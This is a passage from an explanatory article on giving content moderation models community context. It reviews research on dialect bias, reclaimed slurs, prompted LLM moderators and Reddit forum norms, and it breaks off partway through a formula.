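# Should content moderation models know which community a message comes from?

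## What does it mean to give a moderation model community context?

Content moderation means deciding which messages an online platform should keep, hide or remove. On large platforms, software does most of the first sorting. A moderation model is the part of that software that evaluates each message. For a long time, most of these models received only the message's text. Giving a model community context means adding information about the community the message belongs to, such as the name and rules of the forum where it appeared, or its author's earlier posts.

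The reason for adding community context is that the same words can mean different things in different communities. Suppose a member of a support forum for gay men writes "So proud of all you f-slurs for turning up last night" the morning after the group's first meet-up, where "f-slur" masks an insult for gay men. Someone else posts the same sentence under a photograph of the meet-up in a forum that exists to mock gay people. The second post is a jeer, while the first is affectionate and uses the word as a reclaimed slur, meaning one that members of the group it targets use to express pride, closeness or shared identity.

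Neither a person nor a machine can tell the two apart from the sentence alone. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how moderation systems handle 300 social media posts that each contain one of three slurs. People from the communities concerned labelled the posts, and the labelling question first asked them to suppose that the author was in-group, meaning a member of the group the word is about. (Everyone else is out-group.) The question thus supplied the author's group membership, which a post seldom states.

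### From message to decision

An automated moderation system uses a model to convert each message into a score, often a number between 0 and 1, or into a label such as "allowed" or "hate". If the output is a score and it exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator, the system warns the author, queues the message for human review, or removes it. Moderators decide the queued cases, and on many platforms authors can appeal.

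Coral's *Toxic Comments*, an early help page for comment software that news sites use, describes a complete moderation process. The software sends each comment to Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which estimates how likely the comment is to be toxic. Each site picks its own threshold; the default is 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

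The largest platforms follow much the same order. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X now moderate first with classifiers, which are models that sort messages into categories. People mostly review edge cases and appeals, or label training data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) adds a last stage, auditing, in which operators search past decisions for bias and test the system for weaknesses.

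Such a system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an acceptable message that the model flags, and a false negative is a violating message that it lets through. Suppose the platform forbids attacks on gay people, and a text-only model, one that judges a message from its words alone, scores the sentence about the meet-up at 0.85. The words are the same in both forums, so the score is too, and no threshold gets both copies right. At a threshold of 0.8, the model flags both, and the copy in the support forum is a false positive. At 0.9, it lets both through, and the jeer is a false negative.

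A Perspective score of 0.85 also does not correspond to how severe a comment is or to how many annotators would object to it, as *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out. Researchers have tended to pick thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. Chance and Chang, for instance, used a threshold of 0.7 for one of Perspective's scores and 0.5 for the score from ShieldGemma, a newer Google moderation model.

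### Place, group and network

The word "community" covers three different things in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

"Community" can mean a place, such as a forum, a chat server, or a comment section. Reddit's content policy uses the word this way, and attributes each forum's culture to the rules its moderators enforce and to its members' votes and discussions. These written and unwritten standards are the forum's local norms. Reddit's administrators also enforce a baseline of platform-wide rules that apply to every community.

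"Community" can also mean a social group whose members share an identity, whether or not they have ever met. Chance and Chang use the word this way when they write of "in-community" annotators. Gay men are a community in this sense, although they have no single location, moderators or membership list.

*Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) treats a person's community as their network neighbourhood, meaning the other users and the content they interact with. The network is the platform's social graph, in which every account is a point and every follow, friendship or reply is a line. In this sense, each account has its own community, with a different set of members.

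Place, group and network often overlap but don't always match, even though the overlap makes it tempting for designers to use one as a proxy for another. The mother of a gay man may post in the support forum every day. A gay man may never visit it and may follow no other gay men. A researcher who studies the mocking forum may have many of its regulars in their network.

### What a model can receive, and where

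Most of the context a moderation model could be given is either venue context, about where a message appeared, or author context, about who wrote it. The surrounding conversation is partly both, because it shows how people talk in that venue and what the author was replying to.

| Information | Kind | What it could add to the sentence about the meet-up |
|---|---|---|
| Forum name and description | Venue | Whether the forum exists for support or for mockery |
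| Forum rules | Venue | Whether members may use reclaimed slurs |
| Past removals | Venue | What moderators did with similar messages |
| Profile text | Author | Whether the author describes himself as gay |
| Posting history | Author | Whether he has used the word before, and how |
| Contacts | Author | Whom he follows and who replies to him |
| Inferred group membership | Author | A guess, from the other items, at whether he is gay |
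| Surrounding conversation | Both | Whether he is answering plans for the evening or a photograph posted for ridicule |

Any of this context can enter a system at several points. The older research mostly used input features, which are data the model receives alongside the text. In the usual construction, as Mishra and colleagues describe it, the system represents the author as a "profile", a row of numbers, and uses it together with the numbers that represent the message. A classifier then learns from labelled examples how to classify the combination. Engineers can fill the profile by hand with traits such as age, gender or number of followers, or have a neural network compute it from the author's past comments or position in the social graph.

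Perspective requests could also include venue information. Google (2020) published client code with one field for a community identifier and another for the article, parent comment or thread. Google explained that norms and rules may differ between communities, and that the identifier was meant to let it explore building community-specific models. Whether or not it built any, Hartmann and colleagues describe a service that gave the same text the same score in every setting.

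Community context can also go in the prompt, the text that a large language model (LLM) receives before it answers. An LLM is a general-purpose model that takes instructions in ordinary language. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric made a separate moderator for each of 95 Reddit forums by giving the forum's rules to a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

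A model can learn community context from its training labels, before it judges any messages. Android Authority reported that Reddit trained the model behind its 2024 harassment filter on moderators' actions and on content that its enforcement teams had removed. News sites that used Coral's software could work with Jigsaw on a data set from their own comment history. A model trained on the support forum's own decisions might allow the sentence about the meet-up without any extra information alongside the message, but it would judge messages from the mocking forum poorly.

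Moderators can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the threshold. A Reddit community that turns on the harassment filter can set it to low or high, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Now Use an AI Model To Fight Harassment*. This method is simple but imprecise. A support forum with a lenient setting keeps its affectionate messages, but it also keeps the same words when a visitor uses them to mock people.

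### From toxicity scores to written rules

For most of the past decade, the standard scoring tool was Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 and offered for free. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times was among the publishers that built it into their comment systems. It scored insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity separately, but its main score was for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that would probably drive someone out of a discussion, but leaves open who that someone is. Hartmann and colleagues object that this definition treats a reaction that varies from reader to reader as a property of the text. The sentence about the meet-up illustrates the problem, since it might drive a gay man out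 of one forum and make him feel at home in the other.

Jigsaw is now withdrawing Perspective. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop working after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't directly help users move to a replacement. The company says it is ending the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this sort has fallen.

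Many newer moderation systems take the rules themselves as input. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) named this approach, in which a language model reads the rules as ordinary text and applies them when it judges a message. They contrast it with the older pipeline, in which specialists write guidelines, annotators label messages by those guidelines, and engineers train a model on the labels. When the guidelines change, the old labels no longer match them, and relabelling is often impractical. With policy-as-prompt, people update the guidelines by editing the text the model reads.

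This makes context easy to add. In the older pipeline, a model needed training messages labelled according to the support forum's rules before it could follow them. Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), and could hardly assemble a training set for each. With a prompted model, a developer can add a forum's description and rules as one more paragraph in the prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that anyone can download, designed to apply whatever written policy a developer supplies.

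Reddit's version, Rules Hub, became available to newly created forums in August 2026. Reddit's older tool, Automod, mostly looks for particular words and patterns. With Rules Hub, moderators write the rules and a language model judges whether a post violates a rule's intent (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). Moderators choose beforehand whether the system sends a suspected violation to their queue, filters it or removes it automatically. They can test a rule on old posts before turning it on, and they can inspect logs of why the system acted. Moderators from more than 700 communities had tested the tool by then, and Reddit planned a wider release later that year, though it said Rules Hub was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

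A written rule is easy to change, but running a large model on every post is often too slow and too expensive. Kath and colleagues report that platforms typically reserve LLMs for the grey areas that smaller models handle badly. Language models also don't follow written rules as reliably as computers execute code. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which trivial changes of format, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, altered a model's performance. Neumann and colleagues add that a moderation prompt is only one of several layers of instructions, and that the model developer's instructions take precedence. A general instruction that a forum's moderators have never seen could therefore override the forum's permission for reclaimed slurs.

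Applying a rule may also require facts that better wording cannot supply. If the support forum allows gay men to use the f-slur among themselves, the model needs some way to tell whether the author is a gay man. The obvious remedy is to give it more information about the author.

Information about the forum or the author can spare a friendly message from removal and expose a hostile one, and researchers have measured how much venue information helps. The same information can lead a model to treat an ordinary remark as abuse because its author has the wrong contacts. It can also lead a model to enforce the majority's taste on a community's own minorities, such as members of the support forum who use the word differently from the rest. And a record that an account posts in a support forum for gay men can expose the sexuality of someone who has told nobody about it. The accuracy a design gains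 and the harms it risks depend on which information it uses and where that information enters the system.

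## What goes wrong when a model sees only the words?

Without community context, moderation models can mistake harmless messages for abuse. Researchers have documented such errors since at least 2018, when Dixon and colleagues found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain that Perspective had learned from comments in which people used "gay" as an insult, so it treated the word itself as a sign of abuse.

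### Dialect mistaken for abuse

A message can run into this problem without mentioning a group. Many African Americans, though not all, use a dialect called African American English (AAE), and so do some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared Perspective's toxicity scores for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as harmless, scored 95%.

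To find the source of such differences, Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train moderation models. Crowdworkers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in one and 100,000 in the other. The team estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that had learned from geotagged tweets and census data which words are typical of which populations. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

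They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted each classifier's errors by dialect. "White-aligned" here means wording typical of areas with many white residents.

| Collection | Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Labels a tweet "offensive" when the workers did not | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller | Passes an offensive or hateful tweet as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
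| Larger | Labels a tweet "abusive" when the workers did not | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger | Passes a hateful, abusive or spam tweet as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first classifier was correct about 91% of the time overall, but that figure doesn't show how its errors differed by dialect. The classifier was too harsh on African American English (AAE) and, by the same measure, too lenient on white-aligned English.

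These counts rely on the workers' labels being correct, but Sap and colleagues suspected that the labels were part of the problem. To test this, they had three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a proxy for the author's race. The researchers asked the third group to consider the author's likely race, which they had inferred from the dialect.

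Workers who saw only the text rated tweets in African American English (AAE) as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% when workers saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they were prompted to consider the author's likely race. When workers rated whether each tweet offended them personally, only the prompt about race made a significant difference.

The experiment shows that a label can change when the labeller learns something about where a tweet comes from, but not that the new labels were more accurate, because the researchers had no independent record of what the people tweeting meant. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced their answers. If it did, the same information could also lead workers to excuse an AAE tweet that was abusive.

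Davidson and colleagues reached a similar result in the same year, using simpler classifiers and five collections of tweets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They ran each classifier on tweets by people who wrote mostly in Black-aligned or mostly in white-aligned language. One classifier labelled 17% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. The gap was in the same direction for almost every collection and category.

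Those percentages show how often tweets were flagged, not how often the flags were wrong, since nobody had checked which tweets were abusive. The two sets of tweets also differed in vocabulary. A variant of the n-word that ends in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, was 15 times as common in the Black-aligned set. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among tweets that shared a keyword. Most of the gaps narrowed, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the "-a" variant, the same classifier labelled 58% of the Black-aligned ones hate speech, against 65% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets with the b-word, an insult for women, a classifier trained on another collection labelled Black-aligned tweets hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. A few conspicuous words explain part of the disparity, but some of it seems to come from more ordinary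 features of the dialect. Both teams used the same program to estimate dialect, so any flaw in it would affect both results.

Later studies found the same pattern in LGBTQ speech. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) reported that Perspective rated some drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of gender-queer people's language by Dorn and colleagues (2024) as evidence that hate speech models disproportionately flag reclaimed slurs when LGBTQ people use them among themselves.

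### Reclaimed slurs and language models

The 2019 classifiers were small and trained on narrow collections of tweets. Large language models are trained on far more text, including many conversations in which people use slurs affectionately, so they might do better.

Chance and Chang tested this on their 300 posts: 100 contain the n-word, 100 the f-slur and 100 the b-word. They audited four moderation models and four general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, and used Perspective as a baseline. For each post, they compared the system's output, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the majority view of at least five annotators.

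They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the system and the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The correction for chance matters because the annotators considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed, so a rule that labels every post "reclaimed" would agree with them about 59% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

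Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from -0.10 to 0.30, depending on the system. Agreement was highest for the b-word, whose reclaimed use has spread well beyond the group it targets. It was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system had a negative kappa and the best reached only 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory use as harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses and put them in largely the same hazard categories as the derogatory posts.

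Chance and Chang then gave a fuller prompt to the systems that accept instructions. For the four general-purpose models, they defined reclaimed and derogatory use and instructed the model to assume that the author belonged to the group. Performance improved for GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 but declined for Llama 3.1 and WildChat.

The models' explanations changed more consistently than their decisions. Whichever label a model chose, its explanations began to use many words from the definitions. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a post with the n-word was derogatory.

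ShieldGemma, which outputs a probability instead of an explanation, was given an extra sentence saying that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its average score then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it let more friendly messages through but was also more likely to miss real insults. Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to general leniency. Because the score fell more for reclaimed posts, the model may also have distinguished slightly between the two kinds of post.

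The annotators were told to suppose that the author was in-group, but the first prompt didn't tell the models this. Some of the disagreement under that prompt therefore comes from the missing fact rather than from misreading the post. This supports the case for author context, but only up to a point. Even when the prompt told the models to suppose that the author was in-group, only two systems, GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model, were right more often than the rule that labels everything "reclaimed".

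The audit is also small, and its annotators often disagreed. WildGuard's developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so Chance and Chang had to treat its verdict of "harmful request" as "derogatory". The audited models are about two years old and several generations behind those in use in late 2026, so the figures don't show how well the best current models perform.

### The group or the slur?

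Slurs are an extreme case. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) examined text about nine groups more generally, including women, men, LGBT people, disabled people and non-Christians. They ran nearly 570,000 texts, from online comments to film plots, through five moderation systems: Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt.

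For each group they took the texts that a service should have let through. They divided the service's false positive rate on those texts by its false positive rate on the whole data set. A ratio of 1 means that the group fares no worse than average, and a ratio of 2 means that the service wrongly flags text about it twice as often. (For services that return scores instead of flags, they compared median scores.)

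Every service had a ratio above 1 for at least one group, and most reached 2 or 3. Text about non-Christian religions had high ratios across the services, but the problem also affected majority groups. On ordinary online comments, Llama Guard's highest ratio, 2.33, was for text about white people. Perspective did best, and its highest ratio was 1.58, for LGBT-related comments. Proebsting and colleagues note that Jigsaw had worked on this problem for years, and they take the result as a sign that other companies could reduce it too.

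A ratio measures how unevenly a service's errors are spread across groups, not how many errors it makes. With the prompt it was given, Claude wrongly flagged about 60% of all the acceptable online comments. That error rate is a serious problem for any forum, whichever groups its members belong to.

The services often flagged text for reasons that followed stereotypes. They were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful. Some of this came from the identity words alone. One data set inserts different group names into the same short phrases, such as "hug gay". OpenAI had trained its service on sentences of this type, and the ratio for most groups fell to roughly zero, but for LGBT terms it was still 3.59.

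The choice of vendor also matters. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems that classify hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication. The systems agreed more closely on statements about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about people's education, interests or class.

In most of Proebsting and colleagues' data, the effect of a group's name cannot be separated from the effect of the rest of the text. Film plots about men, for instance, may contain more violence than film plots about other groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, addressed this by keeping the wording fixed. They used HateCheck, a public suite of short test sentences in which 421 templates each have versions for seven groups that are identical except for the group's name.

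In September 2026 they ran the suite on four current models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on acceptable ones.

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the acceptable sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but most of this gap came from items that HateCheck contains only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared only identical templates, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that extended almost to zero. Of GLM's 13 false positives on sentences about Black people, 8 involved reclaimed slurs. False positives on sentences about gay people also came largely from reclaimed slurs and from harmless words that look like slurs.

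This result narrows the case for context but doesn't eliminate it. These four models rarely flag a sentence just because it names a group, so the error that Dixon and colleagues found in 2018 is largely absent, and context would correct little there. The models still make errors on reclaimed slurs. Wang and Song attribute the apparent gap between groups to the composition of the benchmark. That is a fair description of a test suite, but a support forum whose members call each other by a reclaimed slur has much the same composition, and its members would encounter the errors every day.

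Wang and Song also found errors that community context would probably not fix. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech, although it needed no information beyond the wording to treat the two alike.

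MiniMax flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it, even though its explanations described the words as a quotation.

A written definition of hate speech did not solve the problem of missed statements about women. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, Hy4's excess of missed statements about women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change within the margin of error. The definition does not list immigrants, and Hy4's excess of missed statements about them clearly rose, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Its explanations cited their absence from the list. Moderators who write rules for a prompted model could cause the same kind of gap by leaving a group out.

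HateCheck's sentences are short, artificial and in English, and real posts are messier. All four models come from Chinese developers, and other current models may have different gaps.

### Gaming, sports and television

Communities unrelated to identity also use words in ways that outsiders misread. In *Needling Through the Threads*, Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a tool that charts activity, votes and Perspective's toxicity scores across a Reddit forum's threads. Ten moderators tried it on recent posts from forums they ran.

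Six of the ten raised the problem of local language. A gaming forum moderator said phrases that look toxic can be praise among players. A sports moderator had a similar concern about the emotional way fans talk. Moderators of a television forum and another gaming forum pointed to jargon and fictional context. For example, a fan who writes that a character deserves to die is usually talking about the plot.

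The interviews show that moderators recognise the problem, but not how often it occurs. Eight of the ten moderators also valued the features that used toxicity scores, and one described a score as a second opinion when unsure. The moderators could change the threshold above which the tool highlighted a comment, and they did so about 270 times per session on average. One had to adjust it repeatedly to find the right sensitivity for the community.

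A text-only score can evidently help a moderator decide which thread to open first. A false positive then wastes a few seconds of the moderator's time. The same error harms the author much more when a system removes the post automatically, so the case for context is strongest for automatic removal.

### Abuse that looks harmless

Text-only models also miss coded insults. Suppose the regulars of the forum that mocks gay people agree to call them "florists". One of them posts "Lovely to see so many florists out last night" under the photograph of the meet-up. Nothing in the words would lead a text-only model to flag the post. The forum's description, the moderators' past removals or the author's earlier posts could all reveal the code. Banning the word "florist" would catch the post, but it would also catch harmless posts about people who sell flowers.

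Liu and colleagues say that text filters handle coded language badly and may overlook politely worded harassment. There is less evidence on missed abuse than on false positives, partly because of what researchers chose to measure. Proebsting and colleagues, for example, deliberately left missed abuse out of their audit. The missed statements about women in Wang and Song's tests were openly hostile, so they provide little evidence about coded language.

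However, moderation models can miss even open slurs. In Chance and Chang's audit, OpenAI's moderation model gave hate scores near zero to many posts in which annotators considered the b-word derogatory. It also often gave high scores to reclaimed uses, so no threshold would cleanly separate them from derogatory ones.

### Why leaving the community out is not neutral

A text-only model can treat groups differently even without information about who the author is. The classifiers of 2019 received no information about race, yet they flagged Black-aligned tweets far more often than white-aligned ones. A later section discusses whether, in theory, ignoring group membership makes a decision fair.

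The program that both teams used to estimate dialect works from a tweet's words alone, so the words already contain a signal of the writer's community. The signal is weak; in one data set that Sap and colleagues used, the correlation between AAE wording and authors' self-reported race was only 0.21. But a moderation model can treat a community differently without identifying any of its members correctly, if it has learned to associate the community's spelling and vocabulary with the label "offensive".

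A model that isn't told who wrote a message can also end up assuming an identity for the author. Chance and colleagues, who assembled the 300 posts that Chance and Chang later used, asked community members whether they would report each post, first if its author belonged to their group and then if the author was an outsider. Except for the b-word, Perspective's scores matched the answers about outsiders more closely. A model with no information about the man who wrote about the meet-up in the support forum may therefore score his message much as if an outsider had written it.

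## How much does knowing the forum improve decisions?

Knowing the forum is useful only where forums differ. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) mapped those differences on Reddit by looking for the norms behind 2.8 million comments that the moderators of 100 top forums had removed over ten months. They found norms at three levels. Macro norms hold across most of Reddit, meso norms hold in certain groups of forums, and micro norms hold in individual, relatively unusual forums.

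In *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023), for example, personal attacks break a macro norm, answering with a meme breaks a meso norm, and offering tips about commerce breaks a micro norm. Local norms can also contradict each other. Reddit users can give medical advice in the AskDocs forum but not in one about bodyweight fitness.

A text-only model can learn a macro norm, because comments that break it are unwelcome nearly everywhere, but it cannot allow medical advice in one forum and forbid it in another. Knowing the forum can also help when the rules are identical, because the same words can mean different things in different forums. For example, the sentence about the meet-up is an attack in the mocking forum but not in the support forum.

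### The forum's name and the meaning of a slur

Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, tested how knowing the forum affects the interpretation of meaning. They used 39,811 Reddit comments from 2007 to 2019, all containing a slur. Annotators had labelled 20,531 of them derogatory. Of the rest, 16,729 were neither derogatory nor reclaimed, 553 were reclaimed uses, and 1,998 were homonyms, which are different words with the same spelling. In a forum about Hondas, for example, a word used elsewhere as a slur for trans people is short for "transmission".

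The team first built forum embeddings. An embedding represents something as a row of numbers, so that similar things have similar rows. They took Reddit's public comments up to September 2019 and counted a user as active in a forum after ten comments there. For about 10,400 busy forums and 12.2 million users, they filled in a table whose entry A_ij is the number of active users that forums i and j share. GloVe, an algorithm designed for words that occur together, condensed the table into 150 numbers per forum. The similarity of two forums is then the cosine of the angle between their rows:

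sim(S_i, S_j) = (S_i · S_j) / (|S_i| |S_j|)

The result is 1 when the two rows point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common.

The team tested the embeddings with arithmetic. For example, adding the embedding for Toronto's forum to the one for baseball gives a result close to the embedding for the Toronto Blue Jays forum. In 81% of 157 such tests, the correct answer was among the five nearest forums. The embeddings also separated friendly forums from hostile ones, although nobody had labelled them as either. The nearest neighbours of one forum for gay men were three other supportive forums for gay people, while racist forums clustered with other racist forums. Although the embeddings describe forums, they were built from the posting histories of millions of people.

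Kurrek and colleagues then trained four versions of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, to classify comments as derogatory or not. The first received only the comment. The second received the forum's name before the comment, and the third received it after the comment, with a marker separating the two. The fourth also received the names of the five forums with the most similar embeddings.

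| What BERT received | Accuracy | Derogatory uses caught | Reclaimed uses flagged | Homonyms flagged | Other acceptable uses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 88.56% | 88.06% | 47.20% | 6.31% | 10.26% |
| Forum name, then comment | 89.05% | 88.08% | 42.31% | 5.36% | 9.38% |
| Comment, marker, forum name | 89.30% | 88.12% | 39.60% | 5.11% | 8.95% |
| Comment, marker, forum name and five neighbours | 89.23% | 87.82% | 39.78% | 4.75% | 8.80% |

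Giving the model the forum's name improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The change was largest for reclaimed slurs, where the false positive rate fell from 47.2% to 39.6%. The best version still flagged reclaimed uses more than four times as often as other acceptable ones.

Adding the names of similar forums did not improve decisions overall. Kurrek and colleagues suggest that this is because their data contained few comments from small forums, where the names should help most. Ye and colleagues trained models on comments from groups of similar forums. Adding comments from a forum about Islam improved one model's decisions in a forum about Judaism, but adding a third forum, about Christianity, brought no further improvement. A second model's results were erratic. Using information from similar forums remains a plausible way to improve decisions in forums with little data, but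 the evidence for it is weak.

The team also gave the forum's name to a logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. Its accuracy barely changed (80.03% without the name, 80.02% with it). With the name, it flagged fewer acceptable comments but missed more derogatory ones. In this kind of model, a forum's name can only raise or lower the score of every comment in that forum by the same amount, much like setting a separate threshold for each forum. BERT can combine the name with the wording, so the same word can count for more in one forum than in another.

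### 1,364 decisions corrected, 1,067 spoiled

Accuracy changed only slightly, even though the best version of BERT classified 2,431 comments, about 6% of the total, differently from the text-only version.

| Comments | Wrong without the name, right with it | Right without the name, wrong with it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 765 | 480 | 285 |
| Derogatory | 599 | 587 | 12 |
| All | 1,364 | 1,067 | 297 |

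Kurrek and colleagues discuss in their text the 1,364 mistakes that the forum's name corrected, but the 1,067 it introduced appear only in a table. That is about three new mistakes for every four corrected. Total errors still fell by 297, from 4,556 to 4,259, or about 6.5%. But an operator who switched to this model would have to explain 480 new false positives to people whose comments the old model had left alone.

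Nearly all of the net gain came from wrongly flagging fewer acceptable comments. False positives fell by 285, of which about 219 were uses that were neither derogatory nor reclaimed, 24 were homonyms and only 42 were reclaimed slurs. The false positive rate for reclaimed slurs fell from 47.2% to 39.6%, a difference of 42 comments out of 553, and another sample could easily have produced a difference several points larger or smaller.

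Adding the forum's name changed which derogatory comments the model caught much more than how many. The model with the name caught 599 insults that the text-only model missed, but missed 587 that the text-only model caught. In the paper's examples, the newly caught insults came largely from hostile forums and the newly cleared comments largely from supportive ones, which suggests that the model had learned to flag comments more readily in hostile forums and less readily in supportive ones. If so, it would also be more likely to let through a visitor's insult in a support forum and to flag a harmless remark in a hostile one. Kurrek and colleagues don't report which forums produced the 1,067 decisions that became wrong when the name was added. A later section discusses who bears errors of this kind.

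Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the forum. Two training runs of the same model rarely classify every comment the same way, and the paper doesn't report how often two text-only runs differ. These random differences would add to both columns of the table, so the net gain is a better guide to the effect of the forum's name than either column alone.

The test also favoured knowing the forum's name. Some of the data came from forums that researchers had chosen for being supportive or hostile, so the name was unusually informative. The team also split each forum's comments between the training and test data, so the model had usually seen other comments from the same forum. The results don't show how well the model would handle a forum it had never seen.

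### Whether to remove a comment, or which rule to cite

Most moderation decisions don't involve slurs. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (*Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, 2021) collected about 20,000 removed Reddit comments for which a moderator had publicly cited a rule. They matched each one with up to two comments that stayed up under the same post. The dataset, NormVio, covers about 3,200 forums. They sorted the violated rules into nine types, including incivility, harassment, spam, format and off-topic posts, and trained a separate BERT classifier to detect each type.

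They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged comments that really are violations, and recall (R) is the share of violations that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Park and colleagues computed F1 separately for violations and non-violations and averaged the two scores, so a model does well only if both are high.

The best model received each comment with the forum's name in front of it and reached an F1 of 78.64 out of 100 across the nine types. Park and colleagues describe this as almost 50% better than baselines without context. But those baselines included Perspective, which Jigsaw didn't design to detect spam or formatting errors, so much of the difference comes from training on the right kind of removals. The comparison is fairer for incivility, where adding the forum's name raised F1 by 8 points. Adding earlier messages from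 the thread helped the model recognise violations of rules on format and content, but did little for incivility and harassment.

Giving the model the forum's name helped most with harassment, and Park and colleagues looked at why. The name corrected 154 cases where a comment had been wrongly labelled harassment, but 106 of those comments had broken an incivility rule instead. In one, a player in a forum for the game World of Warcraft Classic called someone a stupid idiot. The text-only model labelled the comment harassment. That forum has no separate harassment rule, so its moderators had removed the comment under the civility rule, and the model given the forum's name labelled it incivility.

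More than two thirds of the corrected harassment errors were about the reason for a removal rather than whether to remove the comment. Correcting the reason is a real improvement for an author who wants to know which rule they broke, but it wouldn't keep any of those 106 comments online.

### Models that read the rules

A forum's rules could in principle guide a model's decisions even in a new forum, while the name helps only if the model has learned something about that forum. In a second experiment, Park and colleagues gave a model a comment and the text of a rule, and asked whether the comment broke the rule. Also giving it the forum's name and the thread made little further difference, so the name and the rules seem to contain much of the same information.

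In *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation*, Xin, Fu and colleagues (2024) report much larger gains. They trained a system to predict which posts moderators would remove from ten fashion forums and ten gaming forums on Reddit. It reached an F1 of 69.23 for fashion and 70.31 for gaming. Without the community rules, F1 fell by about 8 points for fashion and 14 for gaming.

However, the system never reads any forum's own rules. Xin and colleagues pooled the rules of all ten forums in a field and had a program extract recurring topics, six for fashion and eight for gaming. For each topic k, a classifier computes a score for the post c:

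ŷ = σ(W[h_c; h_k] + b)

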